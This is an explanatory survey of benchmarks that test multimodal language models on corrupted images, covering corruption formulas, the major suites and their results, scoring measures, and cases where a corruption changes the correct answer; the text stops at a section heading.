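# Corruption robustness benchmarks for multimodal language models since 2023

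## Image corruption and multimodal models: the background

Corruption robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps working when its input is degraded in ordinary ways, such as by sensor noise, poor focus, heavy compression, fog or camera shake. Benchmarks for it began with image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Since 2023, researchers have applied the method to multimodal models, which take images and text and produce text. (Papers also call these models MLLMs, LVLMs, LMMs or VLMs.) The tester takes an existing set of pictures and questions, distorts the pictures, runs the model again and counts how many more answers are wrong.

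A common corruption is an image distortion that arises without an attacker. It can be a synthetic corruption, which a program computes from a clean image, or a captured degradation, which is already present when the camera takes the picture, as with darkness or camera shake. Most benchmarks use synthetic corruptions because a program can produce them in any quantity and at any strength. Researchers still disagree about how well they stand in for captured degradations.

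### From pixels to text

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the fixed steps that Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, uses to process images. Software first resizes each image to 896 × 896 pixels. The vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into vectors (lists of numbers), divides the image into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels, and produces one vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces the grid to 16 × 16, leaving 256 vectors that each represent a 56 × 56 pixel square. A linear projection, in effect one matrix multiplication, converts each vector to the width that the language model uses internally. The 256 converted vectors, called visual tokens, go into the prompt with the words of the question, and the language model generates its answer one token at a time.

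Other model families keep more of the image's detail. Alibaba's Qwen models accept images at their original resolution, and a small neural network merges every 2 × 2 neighbouring patch vectors into one token, as the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains, so the number of tokens grows with the image. By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), an 896 × 896 image becomes 784 tokens in Qwen3-VL, with 16-pixel-wide patches, and 1,024 in the older Qwen2.5-VL, with 14-pixel-wide patches; Gemma 3 would use 256. Another design cuts the image into tiles. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) describes a Baidu model that uses up to twelve tiles of 448 × 448 pixels, at 256 tokens each, plus one shrunken view of the whole image.

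A corruption test changes an image's pixels before the model's preprocessing, so resizing can alter the distortion before it reaches the encoder. Shrinking a large noisy photograph averages some of the noise away, while a model that works at native resolution may receive all of it. Resizing can also hurt performance by itself, and Li, Wang and colleagues built *Res-Bench* to measure that effect, with 14,400 samples across 12 resolution levels. With closed models, experimenters cannot inspect the resizing step. *BRUCE* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions, submitted its corrupted images as PNG files to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash through the companies' interfaces, and any resizing happened on the companies' side.

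Image corruption can also cause less loss in a model's final responses than inside the model. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found this after adding noise, blur and snow to photographs from Pascal VOC, an object-recognition collection. The paper links the result to another of its findings, that visual information transfers poorly into the response in the first place. Corruption will have little effect on a model that barely uses the image, which makes most of the field's results harder to interpret.

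### The tasks

Most tests use visual question answering, in which the model receives an image and a question and either picks one of several options or writes a short answer. The multiple-choice questions usually come from MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning, and the short-answer questions often come from VQAv2. In captioning, the model writes a sentence describing the image, which is often a photograph from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions. *R-Bench* (2024) covers multiple choice, short answers and captions.

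In image-text retrieval, the model scores how well an image and a sentence match. The tester checks whether the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption, ranks at or near the top of a pool of candidates. The task does not require generating text, and many of the models tested, such as OpenAI's CLIP, only compare vectors and cannot generate it. They are relevant because many multimodal models use a CLIP-style network as their vision encoder.

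### ImageNet-C and the paired design

Nearly all of this work follows the template of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich presented in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They took the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 categories, and wrote programs for 15 types of corruption in four families (noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as JPEG compression). Each type comes at five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The label stays the same because the corruption doesn't change what the photograph shows. Corruptions that vary in nature also vary between images, so no two images have the same fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the 15 test corruptions and supplied one extra type per family for further experiments. Their stated aim was to stop researchers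 from changing the test criteria and picking favourable results.

One of their findings has shaped how people score these tests ever since. ResNet-50 mislabelled 23.9% of clean images, against 43.5% for the older AlexNet. Its mean corruption error, their summary measure for corrupted images, was about three quarters of AlexNet's. But the increase in errors from clean to corrupted images had not shrunk, and by their relative measure it had grown slightly. ResNet-50's advantage on corrupted images came largely from being more accurate in general.

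To tell these things apart the tester needs the same question on the same picture, once clean and once corrupted. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone blurs one street photograph and puts five questions to a model:

| Question | Right answer | Answer, clean image | Answer, blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the bus? | red | red | red |
| What number is on the bus? | 47 | 47 | 41 |
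| How many people are waiting? | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Is it daytime? | yes | yes | yes |
| What is the man holding? | umbrella | bag | umbrella |

Clean accuracy, the share of right answers on the undistorted image, is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Accuracy on the blurred image is 60%. The accuracy drop is the difference, 20 percentage points:

accuracy drop = clean accuracy − accuracy on corrupted images

Pairing also shows that the model lost two correct answers under blur and gained one, which the single figure hides. Such gains can outweigh the losses and make the drop negative, as Xing, Guo and colleagues found in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). The baseline matters too, because not every paper measures the drop from the clean image. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) defines its drop as the relative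 loss between the first and fifth severity levels, which leaves out any loss already present at the mildest level.

Paired comparisons require a clean version of each degraded image. ExDark, a collection of real low-light photographs, has no clean versions, so *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) could use 543 ExDark images only for a side experiment and had to run its clean-to-degraded comparisons on synthetically darkened images.

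### Corruptions, attacks and other shifts

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the pixels that somebody has optimised against a model, often one too small for a person to notice. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast in two formulas. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with label $y$ and a set $C$ of corruptions, corruption robustness is an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

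This is the probability of a right answer over the corruptions that the model is likely to meet. Adversarial robustness is a minimum:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p < b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the most damaging perturbation whose size stays under a budget $b$. Corruption from weather is not selected to be the worst case, so a model can perform well on average across such corruptions but still fail under $\delta$.

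Vision encoders hardened against adversarial attacks can also do worse than ordinary ones on corrupted images. In *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), hardened encoders from earlier work lost more than 50% of their captioning performance on COCO images with snow, frost, blur, noise or fog, and the unhardened CLIP encoder did best on every corruption type. In other cases, adversarial defences help. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence, which attackers had already bypassed, still made a classifier's predictions much steadier under small everyday changes. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports that encoders with large-scale adversarial training handled corruptions better than other hardened encoders did. Because results on attacks do not settle how a model will handle corruptions, both have to be tested.

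Images can also be unfamiliar without being damaged. ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects in other styles, and ObjectNet varies viewpoint and background. *MultiTrust* (2024), a broad trustworthiness benchmark, tests models on artistic images and on pictures from MRI and infrared sensors, and classes these tests as "out-of-distribution" robustness, separate from attacks. Such tests usually use new pictures, so a lower score may only mean that those pictures are harder. The distinction between unfamiliar and corrupted images is not always clear. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) includes rotations, mirror flips and watermarks among its 49 distortions, and a mirror flip can change the correct answer to a question about left and right.

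### What changes when the model answers in words

Unlike an image classifier, a multimodal model can often answer a benchmark question correctly without the image, because it still has the question text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the questions alone. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was generally higher on the medical ones. They also trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outperformed both the frontier multimodal models and radiologists without access to the X-rays.

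Accuracy on multiple-choice questions has a floor well above zero because some random guesses are correct. *ChEF* (2023), an early evaluation framework, calculated that random guessing scores 27.57% on MMBench and 35.80% on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. It found that corruption barely changed the raw accuracy of 2023 models but greatly reduced the part above random guessing. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), which degraded images for 25 open models, blur and occlusion lowered accuracy to the guessing level but no further.

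The remedy is to run the test a third time without images and subtract that accuracy from the clean accuracy. Saxena and colleagues call the difference the visual gain. Across nine open models it averaged 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects, so corruption has far less room to lower accuracy on MMMU-Pro. Asadi and colleagues found that accuracy without images fell markedly when they told the model that the image was missing and that it should guess, so the visual gain depends partly on the wording of the no-image prompt.

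Questions that can be answered without the image also make a benchmark less sensitive to corruption. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) ran three small models on 4,000 multiple-choice questions under 19 corruptions at five severities. They discarded 2,250 questions for which at least one model never changed its answer as any corruption grew stronger, then selected 849 of the rest for variety and sensitivity. The resulting benchmark is more sensitive, but it overstates how often corruption matters in ordinary use because it leaves out the cases where corruption did nothing.

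An answer that stays the same as an image is degraded is hard to interpret. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested three small open models at seven levels of blur. On RePOPE, which consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, not far above chance. Yet the answers that stayed the same at every level were 93.3% correct. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of these answers concerned objects large enough to survive the blur and how many just followed what the question made likely.

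Free-text answers are harder to score than a classifier's categories, which are either right or wrong. A multimodal model may write "a double-decker" where the reference answer is "bus", so the tester needs a rule for similarity or a second language model as a judge, and either can make mistakes. Language models also usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same clean image can produce two different answers. *BRUCE* deals with this by switching off the randomness and using multiple choice. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions*, also switched it off wherever they could, but warned that doing so may understate what a model can do.

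Finally, an ImageNet photograph comes with one label, but a photograph in these newer tests often comes with several questions. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* uses a subset of MMBench with 591 questions on 149 images, about four per image. The questions range from the emotion an image conveys to the exact location of an object. Corruption can affect some questions about an image more than others, as when blur leaves a bus's colour visible but makes its number unreadable. A robustness score therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. When Sui and colleagues selected questions for sensitivity, the share about web pages, maps and charts rose, and the share about driving and coarse perception fell.

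### The main suites by date

The suite that goes by the name MMRobustness, from *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models Under Distribution Shift*, belongs to the generation before large language models joined the pipeline; it applies 17 image perturbations to 12 models on tasks that include retrieval and captioning. The later ones, in order:

- June 2023: *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023) compares ways of adapting a model to new tasks, under both image and text corruptions.
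- November 2023: *ChEF* includes a corruption test on MMBench and ScienceQA.
- January 2024: Zhang and colleagues release MMCBench, which covers 29 image corruptions and scores captions by similarity.
- July 2024: *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) makes the claim to be the first large-scale one for that task.
- October 2024: *R-Bench* follows an image from the user's camera to the model through 33 kinds of corruption.
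- October 2025: Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, raise the number of corruption types to 40 and break scores down by capability.
- November 2025: Sui and colleagues publish their 849 sensitive questions as Bench-C.
- March 2026: *VLM-RobustBench* tests 49 distortions on MMBench and MMMU-Pro.
- April 2026: *CLEAR* (2026) introduces MMD-Bench, which adds degradations of controlled severity to six existing benchmarks.
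- June 2026: *RoboStressBench* (2026) turns to physical disturbances in the scenes that robots work in.
- August 2026: *BRUCE* escalates corruption on chemistry and mathematics questions for seven models, closed ones among them.

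## Which distortions the synthetic suites apply

Most of the suites take their distortions from the same few programs. Zhang and colleagues assembled MMCBench from a code library based on ImageNet-C and from imgaug, a general image-editing library. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, by Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues, also draws on ImageNet-C and imgaug. Saxena and colleagues reused ImageNet-C's corruption types where they overlapped with their own list, but set the strengths themselves. As a result, the definition of defocus blur is largely the same across the suites, but the amount applied varies more.

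### How a program computes a corruption

In the formulas below, $x$ is the value of one colour channel at one pixel, from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), and $x'$ is the value after corruption. Programs clip results to that range.

Gaussian noise, which imitates a sensor working in low light, adds an independent random number to every value. The strength is $\sigma$:

$$x' = x + \sigma\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

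Shot noise imitates the graininess that comes from light arriving as separate photons. The usual formula treats each pixel as a photon counter. If a fully bright pixel would collect $\lambda$ photons on average, then

$$x' = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{Poisson}(\lambda x)$$

The average of $x'$ is $x$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{x/\lambda}$, so fewer photons mean more noise, and bright areas fluctuate more than dark ones. The appendix by Ishmam and colleagues gives a cruder formula that adds a Poisson random number to every pixel regardless of its brightness. Since a Poisson number is never negative, that formula would also make the whole picture lighter, though their code may differ from the appendix.

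A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights form a small grid called a kernel, $K$:

$$x'(i,j) = \sum_{u,v} K(u,v)\, x(i-u,\, j-v)$$

Defocus blur uses a filled disk as its kernel, because an out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disk. Motion blur uses a short line along the direction of movement. Glass blur smooths the image slightly, swaps each pixel with a randomly chosen close neighbour, and smooths again. This preserves colours and large shapes but breaks up fine edges, as frosted glass does.

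Fog in ImageNet-C's code is a cloud-like random texture $m$, which the program adds to the image with strength $t$ before rescaling by the image's brightest value:

$$x' = (x + t\,m)\cdot\frac{x_{\max}}{x_{\max}+t}$$

Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The synthetic fog formula doesn't account for distance, so it applies the same fog to a car at ten metres and a car at a hundred.

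JPEG compression splits the picture into brightness and colour channels and cuts each channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It then rewrites every block as 64 frequency coefficients, from smooth gradients to fine detail. Each coefficient $F$ goes through a rounding step of size $q$:

$$F' = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(F/q)$$

Lower quality settings use larger steps, which round small coefficients to zero, mostly those for fine detail. Pixelation shrinks the image to a fraction of its size and enlarges it again. Ishmam and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values and should give softer edges than the hard squares familiar from pixelated faces.

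An elastic transform leaves the pixel values mostly alone and moves them. The program draws a random field of small shifts $(u,v)$, smooths it so that neighbouring pixels move together, multiplies it by a strength $\alpha$, and reads each output pixel from the shifted position:

$$x'(i,j) = x(i + \alpha u_{ij},\; j + \alpha v_{ij})$$

Straight lines come out wavy, as in a reflection on water.

The strength settings matter as much as the formulas. These are the ones that Saxena and colleagues chose for VLM-RobustBench:

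| Corruption | Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Shot noise | scale (lower is noisier) | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Defocus blur | disk radius, pixels | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Motion blur | kernel size | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Glass blur | smoothing width | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Fog | intensity | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| JPEG compression | quality | 80 | 50 | 20 |
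| Pixelation | size after shrinking | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Elastic transform | deformation strength | 30 | 80 | 180 |

The same severity label can mean different strengths in different rows. If the shot-noise scale is $\lambda$ in the formula above, a mid-grey pixel at the low setting has a noise level of $\sqrt{0.5/25}$, about 0.14, which is more than Gaussian noise at the high setting. Saxena and colleagues describe their schedules as visually ordered within each type, which does not imply equal strength across types. Blur radii are also measured in pixels, so a five-pixel radius that ruins a thumbnail would barely show on a large photograph. Zhang and colleagues avoid this variation by using 384 × 384 pixel images throughout.

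### The suites side by side

| Suite | Year | Corruptions and strengths | Images and questions | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCBench (Zhang and colleagues) | 2024 | 29 types, light and heavy | LAION-Aesthetics images to caption, one set of 1,000 selected as hard and one random set | 39 |
| Ishmam and colleagues | 2024 | 14 types, five severities | 3,000 images with 16,000 questions from VQAv2 | 6, of which 2 are multimodal language models |
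| MLLM-IC (Qiu and colleagues) | 2025 | 40 types in a three-level hierarchy | Tests of 34 low-level capabilities | Several prominent models |
| Bench-C (Sui and colleagues) | 2025 | 19 types in five families, five severities | 849 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks | 13 |
| VLM-RobustBench (Saxena and colleagues) | 2026 | 42 types at three severities and 7 on-or-off transforms, 133 settings in all | 869 MMBench and 532 MMMU-Pro questions | 11, all open-weight |

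Two more benchmarks from 2025 corrupt the images in existing question sets: TextVQA-C uses questions about text in photographs, and GQA-C uses questions about objects and their relations.

Some corruption types overlap, so counting them overstates a suite's variety. Zhang and colleagues count 29 image corruptions, though their printed list has 28 names. That list includes both impulse noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which is the best-known form of impulse noise and turns a random share of pixels black or white. Cutout and coarse dropout also overlap heavily, since both blank out patches of the image. An average over types counts such near-duplicates twice.

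Nearly all the suites apply one corruption at a time. Sui and colleagues also keep the question and answer options fixed, so that any change in the answer must come from the corruption, though they acknowledge that real pictures often have several faults at once. *ChEF* instead combines corruptions from five categories on each image, each at a random severity. The result is closer to a bad photograph sent through a messaging app, but the score can't show which corruption caused the errors.

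### Three ways to group corruptions

ImageNet-C groups corruptions into four families by cause, and many later papers keep that scheme. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues, 2026), for example, samples several subtypes within each family and applies them to images from existing benchmarks. Grouping by cause is useful to people concerned with a particular condition, such as rain on an outdoor camera.

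Papers put the same corruption in different families. Spatter, the look of liquid on the lens, counts as weather in VLM-RobustBench, as digital in MMCBench and as a physical effect for Ishmam and colleagues. Brightness is digital in MMCBench, an image attribute for Ishmam and colleagues, and part of colour and tone for Saxena and colleagues. Readers therefore need to know which corruptions each family includes before applying a statement such as "models lose most under weather" to another paper.

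The second scheme groups distortions by low-level attribute, the measurable property of the picture that changed, such as brightness, contrast, saturation, sharpness or position. A photograph can be too dark because of the lamp, the exposure or a badly adjusted display. These may look alike from the pixels alone, and grouping by attribute treats them as one fault. Saxena and colleagues use nine groups that mix the two schemes. Weather is a cause, colour and geometry are attributes, and a group called "VLM-specific" (text overlays, watermarks and borders) is neither. They put solarisation in the resolution group, although it inverts the brighter pixels and does not change the resolution.

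The most recent proposal groups corruptions by what they damage. In *Revisiting Visual Corruptions in LVLMs*, Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that corruptions fall along two perceptual dimensions, shape and texture, which produce different kinds of failure. Earlier work had mostly blamed failures under corruption on weak use of the image and too much reliance on what the question makes likely. Qiu and colleagues object that this overlooks how differently the corruptions behave. Their evidence includes a decoding method that needs no training. It builds contrasting views of the input, uses them to estimate shape and texture bias, and corrects the answer for both. They report better robustness across several models and benchmarks.

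Elastic transforms are an intuitive example of shape damage because they bend outlines but leave surfaces recognisable. Noise instead degrades surfaces while outlines stay recognisable. Strong defocus seems to harm both.

Results from VLM-RobustBench partly support sorting corruptions by type of damage. Saxena and colleagues found that operations that resample the image or change its geometry accounted for 65.5% of the cases in which a model lost more than ten points on MMBench, and all such cases on MMMU-Pro. Three of these operations, upsampling, elastic transform and zoom blur, caused most of these losses. Rotation and shear belong to the same group but never appear among any model's five most harmful corruptions on MMBench, so "spatial" damage seems too broad a category to predict the loss.

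### The benchmark of Ishmam and colleagues

Ishmam and colleagues sampled 3,000 images and 16,000 question-answer pairs from VQAv2. They applied 14 corruptions to each image at five severities, producing 210,000 corrupted images, or 213,000 with the clean originals. The corruptions are four kinds of noise (shot, Gaussian, impulse and speckle), defocus and zoom blur, snow, brightness, contrast, saturation, elastic transform, spatter, pixelation and JPEG compression.

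The six models belong to an earlier generation, and only two of them, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, are multimodal language models in the present sense. ViLT, BLIP and VLE are compact networks that choose each answer from a fixed list. Plug-and-Play VQA (PNP) chains separate captioning and question-answering modules without training them for the task. An answer earns full credit if at least three human annotators gave it, and partial credit if one or two did.

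Ishmam and colleagues argue that one average can't serve every user, because some care about mild corruption and others about how fast a model deteriorates. They compute five numbers for each pair of model and corruption, where error is one minus accuracy:

- first drop: the rise in error from the clean image to severity 1, divided by the clean error
- range of error: the gap between the highest and lowest error across severities, divided by the lowest
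- error rate: the slope of a straight line fitted through the errors as severity rises
- average error over the five severities
- average difference between the corrupted error and the clean error

They rescale each number to run from 0 to 1 across all pairs of model and corruption, average over corruptions, and combine the five into a Visual Robustness Error, or VRE:

$$\mathrm{VRE} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k M_k, \qquad \sum_{k} w_k = 1$$

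Lower is better. The weights $w_k$ are equal unless the user changes them.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under corruption | Relative drop | VRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 71.3% | 65.7% | 7.76% | 0.230 |
| BLIP | 78.2% | 71.0% | 9.29% | 0.286 |
| VLE | 77.1% | 69.3% | 10.17% | 0.316 |
| PNP | 64.8% | 44.6% | 31.19% | 0.712 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.35% | 0.258 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 79.8% | 72.5% | 9.21% | 0.290 |

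A second table in the paper has slightly different VRE values for ViLT, BLIP and VLE (0.221, 0.276 and 0.308), but the order is the same.

ViLT, the smallest model, ranks as the most robust, and Ishmam and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness are different things. Part of ViLT's lead comes from how they calculated the scores. They divided the first drop by the clean error to remove the influence of a model's starting accuracy, but this penalizes accurate models. If corruption adds five points of error, the relative rise is 17% for ViLT, which starts at 28.7%, and 25% for LLaVA-1.5 13B, which starts at 20.2%. ViLT did also lose fewer points, 5.6 against 7.3, so the division widens a real gap. LLaVA-1.5 13B still gives the most correct answers on damaged images, and it ranks first when average error gets a weight of 0.6. The rescaling also uses the best and worst values in the comparison,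 so adding a seventh model could change the scores of the other six.

PNP's rise in error under corruption looks suspicious. Its error is 35.2% on clean images and 57.0% under the mildest level of brightness, which left ViLT's error at 28.7%. The four stronger levels add only 1.8 points more. The mildest level of every other corruption raises PNP's error to between 57.2% and 60.3%. An increase of over 20 points that hardly depends on the kind or strength of corruption suggests that the clean and corrupted runs differed in some other way. Ishmam and colleagues attribute the increase to the fragility of PNP's modules, and caution against generalising from one such model.

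Shot noise and zoom blur caused the largest relative drops, at 23.6% and 22.1% averaged over the models. The drop was 6.6% for brightness and just under 8% each for pixelation and JPEG compression. JPEG compression also had little effect on the newer models in VLM-RobustBench: at quality 20, Qwen3-VL models lost 0.3 points on MMBench and InternVL3.5 models lost 0.6. With shot noise at the high setting, they lost 5.1 and 12.4 points respectively, much less than the roughly 30 points both lost with upsampling. The questions and corruption strengths differ between the two sets of results, so they can't be used to measure how far models improved between 2024 and 2026.

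### When the corruption changes the right answer

Every suite with reference answers scores the reply to a corrupted image against the answer written for the clean image. This is fair only if a careful person who saw just the corrupted image would give the same answer. ImageNet-C's category labels mostly meet this condition, but answers to questions about details often don't.

Some transforms replace the right answer with another. Besides swapping left and right, a horizontal flip mirrors any text, such as the number on a bus. A vertical flip swaps above and below. Colour inversion replaces each value $x$ with $1 - x$, which turns a yellow taxi blue. Saxena and colleagues include all three among their on-or-off transforms, with these mean drops over nine models:

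| Transform | Drop on MMBench, points | Drop on MMMU-Pro, points |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Horizontal flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Histogram equalisation | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Channel swap | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Automatic contrast | 0.0 | −0.2 |

They call the vertical flip and the inversion both catastrophic and trivial. The vertical flip did more damage than 39 of their 42 corruptions at the high setting, and they take this as a sign that models rely on pictures being upright.

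Some of the loss comes from the marking. Saxena and colleagues kept the prompts fixed and counted an answer as correct only if its letter matched the original key. They computed every metric on the same questions for all transforms, without removing affected questions, and describe no relabelling. A model that correctly answers "right" about a mirrored street is therefore marked wrong. Under the horizontal flip, 9.0% of MMBench answers went from correct to incorrect and 1.9% went the other way, but these figures don't distinguish models that misread the picture from models that read it accurately.

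Swapping the colour channels gives objects wrong colours, as inversion does, but it lowered the score by only 3.2 points. Questions about colour therefore probably account for a minority of inversion's 10.1-point drop, and the rest would reflect a real difficulty with pictures that look like photographic negatives. This estimate is rough because inversion also changes white, grey and black, which a channel swap does not. The suite has no transform that allows a similar estimate for the flips.

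Mislabelling can also inflate a model's score. Ishmam and colleagues found that ViLT went on naming colours in greyscale images, presumably because it had learned that apples are red. The original answer key would have marked these answers correct even though the colours were no longer in the images. Because the researchers had not relabelled the questions, they left greyscale out of their results. They kept saturation, which raises a similar problem. On questions that begin "What color is", accuracy was 59.7% under changed saturation and 75.6% under pixelation. VLM-RobustBench has the same problem in several places. Its high setting for reduced saturation is a factor of zero, which removes all colour and nearly duplicates the separate greyscale transform. Its high setting for hue shift rotates every colour by 90 degrees.

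Other corruptions erase the evidence and leave no right answer. Pixelation to a fifth of the original size turns a letter 20 pixels tall into four rows of blocks. If a question asks for a bus number that has become unreadable, the model should say so, but multiple-choice tests seldom offer that option. Ishmam and colleagues acknowledge that strong corruption makes some of their questions unanswerable even for people. They consider such cases rare, without giving a count, and judge relabelling by hand too costly. Captioning benchmarks can also penalize caution. Zhang and colleagues attribute MiniGPT-v2's last place in their ranking to its tendency not to caption corrupted images. Whether this was a fault depends on how much of each image remained.

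The largest single loss in VLM-RobustBench may have a similar origin. Upsampling by a factor of six lowered every model's MMBench score by 26 to 34 points, which Saxena and colleagues attribute to interpolation artefacts. But enlarging an image destroys no detail, and Gemma 3 resizes every picture to 896 × 896 pixels, which should undo most of the enlargement. Gemma 3 still lost 32.1 points, compared with only 8.8 when images were shrunk to 15% of their size, which does destroy detail. If the program cropped the enlarged picture back to its original frame, only one thirty-sixth of the scene would remain, which would explain a loss of this size, but the published settings list only a scale factor and interpolation.

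Selecting questions for sensitivity, as Sui and colleagues did, could make the problem worse, since models tend to guess when blur makes a question unanswerable, and their guesses change from one severity to the next.

Relabelling the flips would take little work, because one person could read the 869 MMBench questions once and mark those that mention a side or a piece of text. Finding the pictures where a corruption erased the evidence would take far more, because someone would have to look at each corrupted picture with its question. With 126 graded settings, MMBench alone has about 109,000 such pairs, so checking a random sample is the realistic option.

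## Measuring robustness on questions with one right answer

When a question has one right answer, as in multiple choice, the tester can mark a response right or wrong without judging its wording. Asking each question with a clean image and again with a corrupted version gives four possible outcomes. Each letter below stands for the share of questions with one of these outcomes, and the four shares add up to 1.

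| | Right on corrupted image | Wrong on corrupted image |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on clean image** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Wrong on clean image** | $c$ | $d$ |

In the blurred bus example, $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.4$, $c = 0.2$ and $d = 0$. Most published measures combine these four shares, and different measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Measures built from the four outcomes

Corrupted accuracy is $a + c$, the share of right answers on corrupted images. *R-Bench* calls it absolute robustness. It is the figure that matters when choosing a model for a camera that is always dirty, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost to corruption. A model that scores 60% on corrupted images may have scored 90% or 61% on clean ones.

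The accuracy drop is $b - c$, since clean accuracy is $a + b$ and corrupted accuracy is $a + c$. Models with low clean accuracy can do well on this measure because they have few points to lose, and a model that guesses at random has a drop of about zero. Gains also cancel losses, so a model that loses 30% of the questions and gains 25% has the same five-point drop as one that loses 5% and gains none.

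Accuracy retained divides instead of subtracting:

$$\text{accuracy retained} = \frac{a + c}{a + b}$$

Dividing a model's accuracy on corrupted inputs by its accuracy on clean ones makes a five-point loss count for more in a model that started at 40% than in one that started at 80%. But this ratio doesn't correct for guessing, so a model that falls from 50% to 25% on four-option questions is still credited with keeping half its accuracy, even though it now does no better than chance.

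Consistency is the share of questions on which the model gives the same answer both times. It includes all of $a$ and the part of $d$ in which the model repeats the same wrong option. Because it needs no answer key, it also works on pictures that nobody has labelled. *R-Bench* objects that a model that makes the same mistakes on clean and corrupted images would get a perfect score, and proposes a product instead:

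$$R_r = \mathrm{Score}(\text{key}, \text{clean answer}) \times \mathrm{Score}(\text{clean answer}, \text{corrupted answer})$$

Relative robustness multiplies a model's score on the clean image by a score for how well its answer on the corrupted image matches its clean answer. In multiple choice both scores are 0 or 1, so the product is 1 only when the model is right on the clean image and gives the same answer on the corrupted one. Averaged over questions, relative robustness is $a$, the share of questions the model answers correctly on both images. It can never exceed clean accuracy, so a model that starts at 45% and never changes an answer gets 0.45, while one that starts at 90% and loses a third of its right answers gets 0.60.

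*R-Bench* ranks models by the average of absolute and relative robustness. For multiple choice, this equals $a + c/2$, where $a$ is the share of questions a model answers correctly on both the clean and corrupted images, and $c$ is the share it answers correctly only on the corrupted ones. A question the model gets wrong only after corruption scores zero, the same as one it gets wrong on both images, so the ranking mostly measures accuracy on corrupted images. At the mildest strength, GPT-4o's absolute and relative scores were 0.818 and 0.747, which implies that it answered about 7% of the questions correctly only when the images were corrupted.

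The name is a trap for readers, because the paper behind Bench-C, which also carries the title given by Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs*, uses "relative robustness" for accuracy retained and cites R-Bench for it. On the five bus questions, the two quantities are far apart:

| Measure | Formula | Bus example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted accuracy (R-Bench's absolute robustness) | $a + c$ | 60% |
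| Accuracy drop | $b - c$ | 20 points |
| Accuracy retained (Bench-C's relative robustness) | $(a + c)/(a + b)$ | 75% |
| Consistency | $a$ + repeated wrong answers | 40% |
| R-Bench's relative robustness | $a$ | 40% |

Some benchmarks score the similarity between the model's text and the reference text. For multiple choice, this adds nothing. Sui and colleagues assume that any wrong option letter has about the same small similarity $s$ to the right one. The average similarity is then

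$$(1 - s)\cdot\text{accuracy} + s$$

which always puts models in the same order as accuracy does. It also shrinks the gaps between them: with $s = 0.2$, a ten-point difference in accuracy becomes eight.

### Two models, opposite verdicts

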